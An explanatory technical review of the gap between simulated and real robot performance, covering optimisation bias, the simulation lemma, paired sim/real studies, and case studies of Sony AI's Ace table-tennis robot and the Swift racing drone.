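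These theorems assume that a candidate's error is independent of its true value, which is doubtful for exploits. For example, a stamp that gains speed from a faulty simulated floor also jars the real leg. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that dependence can make even normally distributed errors harmful. If errors vary most among the worst candidates, a large enough search chooses something worse than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the true value falls without limit, although the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of true value. But dependence isn't always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, includes a benign case where the score stops being informative among the top candidates but their true value still reaches its maximum.

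Testing a moderate number of policies can't rule out a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues prove that the result of a search over $N$ candidates depends almost entirely on the top $1/N$ of the score distribution, so finding no problem in a thousand policies is little evidence about a bug that one in a million would trigger. In their tests on real data, which used language-model answers ranked by learned scoring models, more search rarely made the chosen answers worse, and all the clear failures were in code generation.

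### What accuracy over one step guarantees

Engineers often check a simulator by comparing its one-step predictions with measurements. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the reality gap in terms of this one-step error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the bound with exact constants.

The lemma compares the same policy in two environments with the same states and actions. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the two reward functions differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. For the transitions, we take the probability of each possible next state in both environments and add up the absolute differences. From every state and under every policy, this sum must be at most $\epsilon_T$. Half of it is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong outcomes. Then

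$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \leq \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, rewards count over roughly 100 steps, or two seconds of walking at fifty decisions a second. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is then 10,000. If the reward function is exact and the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so that $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the lemma guarantees only that the gap is at most 99. The highest possible return is 100, so this bound is almost uninformative.

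Part of the trouble is that the standard proof counts the same probability as misplaced again and again. Lobel and Parr track how much the two distributions of states still overlap. At least $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, which leads to a smaller bound:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

In the same example, this bound allows a gap of about 50. No smaller bound is possible under these assumptions, because some pairs of environments reach it exactly. For example, a robot might earn 1 per step while standing and nothing after a fall. If it never falls in the simulator but has a 1% chance of falling at each real step, its return is 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality.

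For an ordinary physics engine, the lemma can be even weaker. Most engines are deterministic, so they put all the probability on one next state. If the simulated foot lands a hundredth of a millimetre from the real one, the two distributions do not overlap, $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, and even the improved bound allows a gap of 99. Other bounds avoid this by measuring how far apart the states are and assuming that small differences grow at a limited rate. That assumption is hard to defend when a small difference can determine whether a foot clears a step or catches on it.

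The lemma limits the size of the gap but not its direction. Selection biases the gap towards overestimation, because among policies of similar quality it favours those that score too high in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator can fall short of the best possible policy in the real world by up to twice the bound.

The lemma also requires the error limit to hold in every state, but engineers can only measure errors in states they have data for. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for models trained on recorded data, with a second term that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, as it does during a search. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on average and well calibrated, but whose best-looking decision lies where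 data are sparse and has none of the predicted benefit. Better one-step predictions also do not reliably produce better policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh found that all 18 fine-tuned copies of a learned simulator for the ANYmal robot predicted better than the original, but 13 of them produced failing policies.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to robots whose masses, friction and delays are uncertain. They draw $n$ sets of these parameters at random, build a simulator from each, and train a policy on all of them together (a form of domain randomisation). Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the return of a policy with network weights $\theta$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and let $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ be its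 average over the $n$ simulators. The simulation optimisation bias is

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \geq 0$$

The first term is the average score of a policy tuned to the sampled simulators. The second is the score of the best policy over the whole range of parameters. The bias cannot be negative, because that second policy is also available in every draw, so the tuned policy scores at least as well as it does there. On average, the bias shrinks or stays the same as $n$ increases, because a policy has less chance to specialise in the peculiarities of a few simulators.

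Nobody can compute the bias directly for a real task, because the second term requires the best policy over infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much better a policy could have done, in a procedure they call SPOTA:

1. Train a candidate policy on one random set of simulators.
2. Draw several fresh sets. On each, start from the candidate and train a reference policy.
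3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record the difference in return.
4. Resample these differences to get an upper confidence limit on their average. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise start again with more simulators.

A large difference means that the candidate has specialised in its own simulators. In theory, the estimate errs on the cautious side, because each reference policy has the advantage of being trained on the simulators used for the comparison. In practice, training may not find the best reference policy, and some reference policies perform worse than the candidate. SPOTA then substitutes a better reference policy or counts the difference as zero.

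In one illustration of the bias, a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus must set the spring to keep the flight as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. After 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was still about 0.9 metres. In tests with physical machines, policies trained in a single simulator could balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart in simulation, but failed in all but two trials on the real ball balancer and in every trial on the real cart. Most of the policies trained on many simulators worked on the real machines.

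The definition treats the real machine as one more draw from the same distribution, so $b_n$ does not include an error that all the simulators share. If every simulated warehouse has the same faulty floor, the bias can shrink to zero while search still selects the stamping robot. SPOTA would not detect the error, because the reference policies would learn to stamp too.

### Does more optimisation always mean more exploitation?

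When errors are light-tailed and independent, more search widens the gap between simulated and real results but keeps improving the real result. With heavy tails or harmful dependence, the real result can peak and then decline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves two related results for imperfect reward functions. Unless the reward function contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, a sufficiently capable optimiser does worse than a policy chosen without any such information. But even a crude reward can produce an improvement if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

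In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), agents trained using a neural network that predicted the results of their actions. When the network stayed fixed, its predictions became less accurate as the agents' policy changed. Late in training, the actions it most strongly preferred turned out better in only 53–64% of comparisons, against 88–93% for a network that kept learning from new experience.

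*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found that simulated tests of robot policies best predicted real ones when the policies had been fine-tuned on a little simulator data, rather than none or a lot. With the largest amount, simulated tests still ranked the policies reasonably well, but they predicted the effects of changed conditions worse than with no fine-tuning. Similarly, in *Learning to Fold* (2026), the winner of the online round of a 2026 clothes-folding contest chose an earlier checkpoint for the real robot because the latest ones had adapted most to the simulator's rendering. This was a practitioner's judgement and was not based on a controlled comparison.

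Longer training had the opposite effect in *∇Mimic* (2026), which trained humanoids to imitate recorded movements and scored them in two physics engines. Early in training, policies scored up to about 0.01 higher in the engine they had trained in. After three hours, they showed no measurable loss in the other engine. For comparison, letting the robot's limbs collide with each other lowered one policy's score from 0.87 to 0.75. Both engines used the same model of the robot, so the test could not reveal errors in that model.

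Training in a flawed simulator can also improve a real robot's performance. In *GroundedDream* (2026), reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator raised a two-armed robot's success across four real tasks by 8 percentage points. Correcting the simulator's physical predictions added another 12 percentage points. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a deliberately approximate simulator and found that real success generally rose with simulated success during training. Its policies also kept learning from human demonstrations on the real robot, with 20 to 50 per task, which discouraged them from drifting towards behaviour that worked only in simulation.

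A policy can exploit its reward even while its real success rate rises. *CriticHack* (2026) optimised robot policies against a learned reward based on camera images, then used the simulator's own record of events to measure the results independently. Overall task success went up, but one kind of failure that the reward did not detect became more common.

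## How often do behaviours that work in simulation fail on real machines?

Nobody knows how often this happens in general, but researchers have measured it for particular robots by running the same policies in a simulator and on the machine. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five policies for a low-cost robot arm on 45 table layouts, once each in simulation and once each on the real arm. The policies succeeded in 126 simulated trials, but 57 of those (45%) failed on the real arm. Of the 99 trials that failed in simulation, 10 succeeded on the real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings. A simulator can therefore rank policies correctly even when it predicts their success rates poorly, and most studies concentrate on the ranking.

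### Nine navigation models in one room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether a navigation policy that beats another in simulation will also beat it on a robot. They used Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used in a public contest in 2019. They trained nine models with reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three kinds of visual input and three simulator settings. Each model drove a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, towards a goal given as a distance and direction, and succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

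The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each model made five trips per layout, each repeated for a total of three runs, giving 405 real trips and 405 simulated ones across all models. The real trips took 40.5 hours.

Besides success, the team scored path efficiency. Let $S_k$ be 1 if trip $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_k^*$ the length of the shortest possible path, and $\ell_k$ the length of the path taken. Over $N$ trips, the efficiency score is

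$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k\,\frac{\ell_k^*}{\max(\ell_k,\,\ell_k^*)}$$

To compare the two places, they introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation across models. If model $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages, then

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(r_i-\bar{r})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar{r})^2}}$$

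A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means simulated scores have little or no linear relationship to real ones.

With the contest's settings, the coefficient was 0.603 for path efficiency and only 0.18 for success. Of the 36 pairs of models, 9 ranked in a different order on efficiency in reality than in simulation. Eight of the nine models succeeded on almost every simulated trip but varied widely in real success. Because their simulated success rates were so similar, the coefficient for success depends heavily on the ninth model.

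One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many video games do this to make characters easier to steer. The agents learned to cut corners by driving into obstacles and sliding round them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so a slide round a corner counted as a shortcut through it. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something, so it can't take these shortcuts.

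Kadian and colleagues then searched for better simulator settings. They tried 22 combinations of sliding (on or off) and simulated motor noise (eleven levels), and kept the one with the highest correlation, which had sliding off and no noise. The correlation coefficient rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for efficiency, and the reversals fell from 9 to 5.

The team did not test these settings on fresh data. The search used the same nine models and the same real trips as the final figures, so selection inflates the 0.844, as it does the score of a winning policy. Turning sliding off is independently justified because the real robot stops on contact. The noise setting has no such justification, because real wheels do slip. The team took that setting as a sign that their noise model was wrong, but it could also be due to chance in a small sample.

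With only nine models, chance could have strongly affected the results. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success figure and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Even these intervals treat the models as independent, although they share an architecture and training scenes. The trial is good evidence that sliding distorted comparisons in this room, but weak evidence about how well the tuned simulator would rank new models elsewhere.

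The three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 for path efficiency on real robots, against 0.55 for the other six, which also complicates the paper's statement that sliding policies "fail disastrously" there. But in a larger set of simulated buildings, turning sliding off cut the average of the three from 0.61 to 0.34, while that of the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The models trained with sliding relied on it more, but they could mostly manage without it in a small room with a few boxes.

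### The same robot in other buildings

Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, ran simulation-trained agents on a LoCoBot in a French castle and a modern office building. In the castle, one agent whose training included neither building reached its goal on 8 of 11 simulated trips and all 11 real ones. In the office, the same agent reached its goal on all ten simulated trips but only five of the ten real ones. With so few trips, the improvement in the castle could easily be luck.

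The type of policy also matters. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) compared three kinds of system at finding a named type of object, over 60 episodes in six real homes. A single network trained to turn camera images into movements succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the real homes. A modular system with learned parts rose from 81% to 90%, and a classical one from 78% to 80%. The simulated trials took place in different homes, so the comparison is looser than Kadian's.

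### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Many recent paired tests involve vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Hickok's test included four of them, plus a language model that wrote code to control the arm and used one of the four for grasping. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark, tested three policies in two kinds of scene under several conditions, running each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times in reality. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with real picking trials that other researchers had already run, so the scenes did not match one to one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared three existing simulators with a real arm.

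| Source | What the correlation compares | Real trials | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | 5 policies | 225 | 0.90 |
| *MANIGUARD* | 12 combinations of policy, scene and condition | 360 | 0.91 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Policies on picking tasks | 752 | 0.96 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 policies in each of 3 simulators | 1,115 | 0.79, 0.73 and 0.40 |

The last row gives averages over different kinds of change to the task, such as new lighting or rephrased instructions. Individual correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. Each combination of policy, task and kind of change had five real runs.

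Success rates in simulation and reality can correlate strongly and still differ widely. In a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies succeeded every time on the real robot but only 34% and 64% of the time in simulation. A third succeeded 40% of the time in reality and 0% in simulation, yet the correlation was 0.88. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) correctly identified the better of two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons, but its simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 31 percentage points. In Hickok's test, the simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 points. The reconstruction in *DREAM* (2026) mostly underestimated success rates, by 7 to 14 points.

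*DREAM* reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but each comes from three policies. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Hickok gives an interval of 0.66 to 0.97 for five policies, which appears to reflect uncertainty about how often those five succeed. If the five are treated as a sample of the policies someone might want to test, the interval widens to roughly 0.09 to 0.99.

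Some studies correlate simulated and real results across tasks instead of across policies. *X2Real* (2026) ran one policy on many tasks and found a correlation of 0.84, so the simulated results were a fairly good guide to which tasks are hard. In one task, the policy succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 100% in reality, but it did so in different ways, so similar success rates don't establish that a strategy transferred.

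Simulated scores can also track a policy's progress during training. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found that one policy for packing soft toys performed best after 5,000 training iterations and did worse after 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot. Each saved version had only 16 to 27 test episodes.

None of these correlations provides much evidence about exploits. As Hickok points out, most such studies take policies trained on real data and run them in a simulator, so the policies had no chance to learn the simulator's errors. Hickok's four learned policies did train on simulated data, but they were trained to imitate people steering the simulated arm, not to maximise a score. Kadian's models, by contrast, were each trained to maximise a score over 500 million steps.

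### Walking robots

Paired results are scarcer for walking. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe methods for evaluating walking policies as limited and give no sim-to-real correlation of their own. They ran five controllers on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. On slippery tiled stairs, two controllers survived all 85 steps and the other three managed 12, 18 and 24. Under sudden sideways pulls, survival ranged from 5 to 18 out of 20.

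Four of these controllers also have scores from simulated tests. Their ranking by simulated score matched their ranking by survival under the pulls, but differed from their ranking on the stairs, where two controllers were swapped. Four controllers are too few for a useful correlation, and the simulated tests did not reproduce the real stairs or pulls. In the earlier tests with the Open Ant and the Unitree G1 humanoid, the simulated score did not reliably predict which policy did best on the robot.

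*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) shows how much success on a real robot can depend on how well the simulator models the motors. A policy for the four-legged ANYmal, trained using only the robot's standard description file, stopped walking normally within about three seconds, and a safety crane had to catch the robot. Two other policies, trained with better models of the motors and joints, walked steadily at about 0.85 metres per second. A running policy reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 on the robot, because the battery could not supply enough current.

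### What goes wrong on the way

Aljalbout and colleagues group the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and the design of the whole system. They list typical symptoms of errors in dynamics: wrong masses or friction make a robot overshoot or undershoot, and simplified contacts lead to grasps that slip. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which reduces the available motor torque when the robot is accelerating hardest. A policy trained without a battery model, such as one for running, may therefore require more torque than the motors can produce.

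A reasonable plan can still fail on a real robot when the object deforms. *PGDG* (2026) trained a pair of robot arms to handle a box and ran 40 real trials of each task. The main failure was slipping. The simulated box was rigid, but real cardboard gives way at the surface and its edges become rounded, so the arms lost their grip during sequences of contacts that should have held the box.

A real robot's actuators may not carry out a command in full. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022) describes a robot arm whose joints had more friction and damping than the simulated ones, so every movement was too small. The researchers made the commands slightly larger and halved the rate at which the policy issued them, which gave the arm more time to complete each movement.

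Sensing errors can be larger than the task allows. Using its wheels and motion sensors, Kadian's robot could estimate its position only to within about 40 centimetres, twice the error allowed for success. The team replaced its arm with a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 centimetres. Without the scanner, the robot could have stopped in the wrong place however good its policy was. In Sadek's buildings, glass fronts and mirrors caused sensor errors.

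Delay matters more when a robot is moving fast. Wu and colleagues trained their policies with simulated delays of up to 20 milliseconds, and their robot reached 4 metres per second. At that speed it travels 8 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so a policy trained without delay would react to a position the robot had already left.

An error of a few millimetres can be enough to make a grasping policy fail on a real robot. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy in simulation to pick up objects with a rigid gripper, then raised the real table by 6 millimetres. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials, and 53.3% ended in a safety stop. With a slightly flexible gripper, the same policy lifted the object in 63.3% of trials, and safety stops fell to 16.7%.

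The gripper matters because a softer contact produces less force for the same positioning error. If the contact acts like a spring of stiffness $k$ and the arm drives the fingers a distance $x$ too low, the force is $F = kx$. With illustrative stiffnesses of 10 and 1 newtons per millimetre, a 6-millimetre error produces 60 and 6 newtons respectively. The published percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. If there were 30, the drop in safety stops is very unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for a gain in lifts is borderline.

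### Bad strategy or bad execution?

A policy that slides along walls fails on the real robot because it has learned a shortcut that exists only in Habitat. A policy that drops a cardboard box also fails there, but it has a workable way to turn the box and needs a firmer grip or a better model of cardboard.

Researchers can test whether a failed strategy was sound by helping the robot carry it out without changing the strategy itself. If the robot then succeeds, the strategy was sound. Hughes changed only the gripper, and the grasping team changed only the size and timing of the commands. No such change would let a real robot slide through a corner. Kadian and colleagues instead ran the counterfactual test by turning sliding off in the simulator.

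Some failures could be either exploits of the simulator or execution errors. The plastic bin in Hickok's real set-up was much lighter than the simulated one, and an episode counted as a failure if the bin moved more than half an inch. One policy put a single object in the bin in 9 of 9 simulated episodes but only 3 of 9 real ones. Reaching into a bin and letting go is a sound plan, but the policy could bump the bin without failing only because the simulated one was heavy. The bumping was an exploit if it helped the policy place the object, or an execution error hidden by the heavy bin if it was just clumsy. Hickok attributes most of the failures to the bin's weight, but neither that explanation nor the success rates show which it was.

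Most reports don't make this distinction. They give success rates, or sort failures by what an observer could see, such as a dropped object or a wrong placement. The fall in success rate from 77% to 23% in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* could include some exploits, but the paper's account of the failures points to poor exploration, weak memory and a poor understanding of what objects are.

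Simulated failures need the same scrutiny as simulated successes. In five tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers, Zhou and colleagues found false contacts in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations, which have exact knowledge of every object's position, failed in the same way. A policy with a low simulated score may therefore do better on a real robot without having improved, and in an average across policies, its gain can hide how much others dropped between simulation and the real robot.

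### The failures nobody reports

Published results come from policies that researchers thought worth running on a robot. Lupu and colleagues ran only ten of their 2,304 Open Ant policies on the robot. Wu and colleagues trained each method three times and continued with the run that scored best in simulated tests. This screening is sensible because a bad policy can break an expensive machine, but it removes many likely failures before anyone can count them. Researchers can also fix the simulator and retrain after a failed hardware trial, and report only the version that worked.

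The people who build a simulator usually also report how well it predicts reality. *PolaRiS* (2025) found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance in its own tests, which used 20 real runs per policy in each environment. *SimFoundry*, a competing system, found that most policies did badly in *PolaRiS*, especially on tasks for which they had been trained on real data. *PolaRiS* calls for brief fine-tuning before evaluation, and differences in procedure might explain some of the disagreement. *A Practical Recipe*, which had no simulator of its own to promote, found the lowest average correlation in the table above.

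Weak correlations between simulated and real results do get published when they serve another purpose. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a method for ranking policies with few real trials, even when the simulator is misleading. One task in its appendix, putting a carrot in a bowl, was a useful test of this because the correlation between a learned simulator and the real robot was 0.18. A team mainly trying to validate that simulator would have had less reason to feature the task.

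Even complete reporting would not produce a single failure rate, because people count different things. In Hickok's test, no policy failed completely, 65% of real episodes failed, 45% of simulated successes failed to carry over, and no pair of policies changed order. Any of these results could be used to answer the question, and each would change with another robot, building or simulator. There is also no natural population of simulated behaviours to sample.

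Even for one robot, measuring a success rate precisely takes a lot of time. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes the testing schedules needed for statistically significant results on real robots as "onerous". Reliably distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes nearly 400 trials of each. That would be about 39 hours of robot time per policy if each trial took six minutes, as each trip did for Kadian's robot.

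## Which control strategies found in simulation have worked on physical systems?

Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, learned to rally entirely in a simulator and has since beaten professional players. Other simulation-trained controllers have won drone races against human champions, shaped the plasma in an experimental fusion machine and held balloons in place in the stratosphere. These cases show that a controller can work well outside the simulator it was trained in. It is harder to establish that any of them found a strategy human experts did not already know.

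### Ace's matches

Ace is a table tennis robot with a six-jointed arm on a base that slides in two directions. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three more measure its spin by tracking the logo printed on it. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace's first formal test, in April 2025. Under official rules and with licensed umpires, Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had each trained intensively for more than ten years. It lost both of its matches against professionals, winning one game out of seven.

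A year later, Ace was also beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists matches against eight of them between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world ranking, and Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist. It never beat the eighth, a man, and it lost more matches than it won against another man, Tonin Ryuzaki. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments with no outside umpires. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report eight wins against nine players, apparently because they count a woman who played on two dates as two players. Hirano thought the robot might rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

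Between the two sets of matches, the team enlarged the neural networks, fitted stronger motors, sped up the ball detection, corrected the simulated physics and added shots from real matches to the training. They made these changes together, so the results can't show how much each one contributed.

### Correcting the simulated ball

Ace's rally policy chooses a new movement every 32 milliseconds. Sony AI trained it by reinforcement learning on single shots: a simulated ball arrives, the robot tries to return it, and the reward depends on where and how the ball lands. The simulator computes the ball's flight from

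$$m\dot{v} = -\tfrac{1}{2}c_d\,\rho\,\pi r^2\,|v|\,v + \tfrac{4}{3}c_M\,\rho\,\pi r^3\,(\omega \times v) + mg$$

where $m$ and $r$ are the ball's mass and radius, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ its spin, $\rho$ the density of air and $g$ gravity. The first term is drag. The second is the Magnus force, which makes a spinning ball curve. Separate formulas, with coefficients fitted to measurements, give the bounce off the table and the racket. A small neural network trained on game data then corrects the racket formula, reducing its errors by 4% on average.

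With the published drag coefficient of 0.55, a ball travelling at 20 metres per second slows at about 62 metres per second squared, six times the acceleration of gravity. Small errors in drag therefore have a large effect on a smash. If the true coefficient were 10% lower, the real ball would be about 7 centimetres ahead of the simulated one after a fifth of a second, ignoring gravity and spin, and a shot aimed close to the end of the table would miss the table.

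In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the project's leader, Peter Dürr, says the simulator overestimated drag on very fast shots, so some extreme smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. The team noticed this only once they began playing harder smashes. The simulator had been adequate at the speeds for which they had data, but the search for harder shots took the policy beyond those speeds.

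Strong opponents helped to expose such errors. *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (2026) points out that a skilled player looks for shots a robot cannot handle, and so can repeatedly exploit a small modelling error. A training search, by contrast, favours errors that make the robot look good. The paper fitted and tested new models of flight and bounce using 277 games, with 58,000 segments of flight, 25,000 bounces on the table and 11,000 racket contacts. The new models reduced the median error in predicted landing position by 59% compared with a standard model.

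The engineers also made the robot easier to simulate. Mukai and colleagues explain that stiff motor control and reduction gears limit how much each joint disturbs the others, so a simple model of each joint on its own is accurate enough. They aimed to predict the racket's position to within 4 millimetres. Engineers can narrow the reality gap by improving the simulator or by building a machine that behaves more like it, and Ace benefited from both.

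### Searching for serves

Ace's serves come from a separate search, which produces fixed sequences of movements instead of a policy that reacts to the ball. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm*, describe the current method:

1. The robot tosses the ball from a small cup on its racket handle, with a motion adapted from recordings of people. The team repeats each toss on the real robot and records where the ball goes.
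2. The search chooses up to ten numbers, including the moment of contact and the racket's velocity and angle.
3. A planner turns these numbers into a smooth arm movement, or reports that no feasible movement exists.
4. The simulator plays out the serve. An illegal serve gets a penalty, which is smaller the closer it came to being legal. A legal one earns points for qualities such as spin, speed and a low path over the net.
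5. The search uses the scores to choose the next set of numbers.

In April 2025, the simulator used only the average path of the toss. But real tosses vary even when the motor commands are identical, and 0.7 seconds after release the ball can be about a centimetre off in any direction. From November 2025, the team scored each candidate $\xi$ on several recorded tosses $b_1, \dots, b_K$ and took the average:

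$$\bar{F}(\xi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F(\xi, b_k)$$

Suppose a spectacular serve scores 10 on the average toss, but when it is tested on the recorded tosses, the ball clips the net on half of them and scores −2. If it scores 10 on the other half, its average is 4. A plainer serve that scores 6 on every toss would have lost under the old method but now wins. Sony AI says this change greatly reduced the number of competitive serves the team had to drop because they failed on the robot, but it gives no figures.

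Torrente and colleagues used their final method to generate 100 serves in simulation, 25 for each of four goals. They ran these on the robot without adjustment, and 54 worked. They attributed 16 of the 46 failures to the toss straying outside its usual range, 13 to calibration errors that made the racket hit the ball badly or miss it, and 17 to inaccurate simulated physics, mostly at contact. They suspect that air stirred by the racket pushed some of the tosses off course.

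Few of these failures look like the simulator exploits that Sims's creatures found. If a serve fails because the ball drifted a centimetre, its plan was still sound. The 17 physics failures are more ambiguous, because a search that rewards low, fast and heavily spinning serves will favour any whose spin or bounce the simulator gets wrong in a way that raises their score. The published categories don't distinguish failures caused by this bias from those caused by ordinary simulator inaccuracy.

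The team therefore uses physical trials to choose the serves it takes to matches. For the 2025 matches, a coach picked the difficult serves, and the robot repeated each at least 20 times. A serve entered the library if it failed less than 5% of the time, so a serve tried exactly 20 times had to succeed every time. A serve that fails one time in ten would pass that 20-attempt test about 12% of the time, so the filter removes most of the unreliable serves but not all. If a serve failed too often, the team tried using the ball's measured position to correct the stroke during the toss, and kept the serve if that reduced its failures enough.

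Matches showed that a serve can achieve exactly what the simulated search rewards and still not trouble a good player. In February 2026, after the engineers allowed the arm to accelerate harder, Ace's serves crossed the net with more spin than those of the professionals it had faced, but only 2 of its 125 serves that month won the point directly. In March, the team replaced serves that had tended to lose points, and 23 of 109 won directly. The opponents had also changed, so the replacement may not explain all of the improvement.

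### A shot that an Olympian thought impossible

Kinjiro Nakamura, who played table tennis at the 1992 Olympics, said nobody else could have played one of the shots he saw Ace make. Dürr and colleagues quote him as saying, "I didn't think it was possible." He added that, since it was, a human might be able to do it too.

Nakamura's remark is evidence that the shot surprised someone who knows the game well. It doesn't show that no player had made it before, because he was speaking from memory and did not search match recordings. The paper doesn't describe the shot in enough detail for another expert to check. He also seems to have been impressed by the execution, and a shot can be very difficult without being a new idea. The paper's acknowledgements thank a K. Nakamura for advice and help with testing, so he may not have been an independent judge. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot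 who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) and Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) repeat the remark, but neither quotes a second witness.

His last point suggests a better test. If players studied the shot, learned it and won points with it, that would show that the shot was useful, that it did not depend on a robot's body, and that players had not been using it before.

Ace also hits the ball sooner after the bounce than its human opponents do, even when stepping back from the table would be better. Dürr says this "just emerged" from training and that the team doesn't particularly like it, because it may narrow the range of shots. Match recordings show that the habit transferred to the real robot. But taking the ball early is a familiar style in table tennis, so the habit is more an unplanned behaviour than a discovery.

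Hirano noticed that Ace moves into place quickly, stops and then hits, which makes its shots hard to predict. This came partly from the designers, who had added a reward for the 2026 matches for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early to a good hitting position.

### Swift and later racing drones

In 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift raced three human champions around an indoor track with seven gates. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races and beat each pilot more often than it lost. If each race were a coin toss, Swift would win at least 15 about 21% of the time, so the race results alone are weak evidence that it was better. Lap times are stronger evidence, because the team recorded hundreds of laps by each competitor, and Swift's were faster on average and more consistent.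 Its best three-lap race was half a second quicker than the best by any human.

The team trained Swift's policy in a simulator that modelled the propellers, motors and air resistance, and then corrected that simulator with a small amount of real data. They flew the drone round the track while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. From these flights they estimated the residual $r$, the part of the motion that the simulator had missed. In simplified form, the corrected simulator is

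$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

A second, random correction reproduced the errors the drone made in estimating its own position. The team then continued training in the corrected simulator.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift's flight path with the pilots' paths, which shows more about strategy than race results do. The hardest part of the track was the split-S, a half-roll followed by a descending half-loop through two gates. Human pilots were faster at the beginning and end, but Swift was faster overall because it turned more tightly. The pilots also turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. They suggest that people plan only about one gate ahead, while reinforcement learning can give up some speed now for a better total time, but they did not test this separately.

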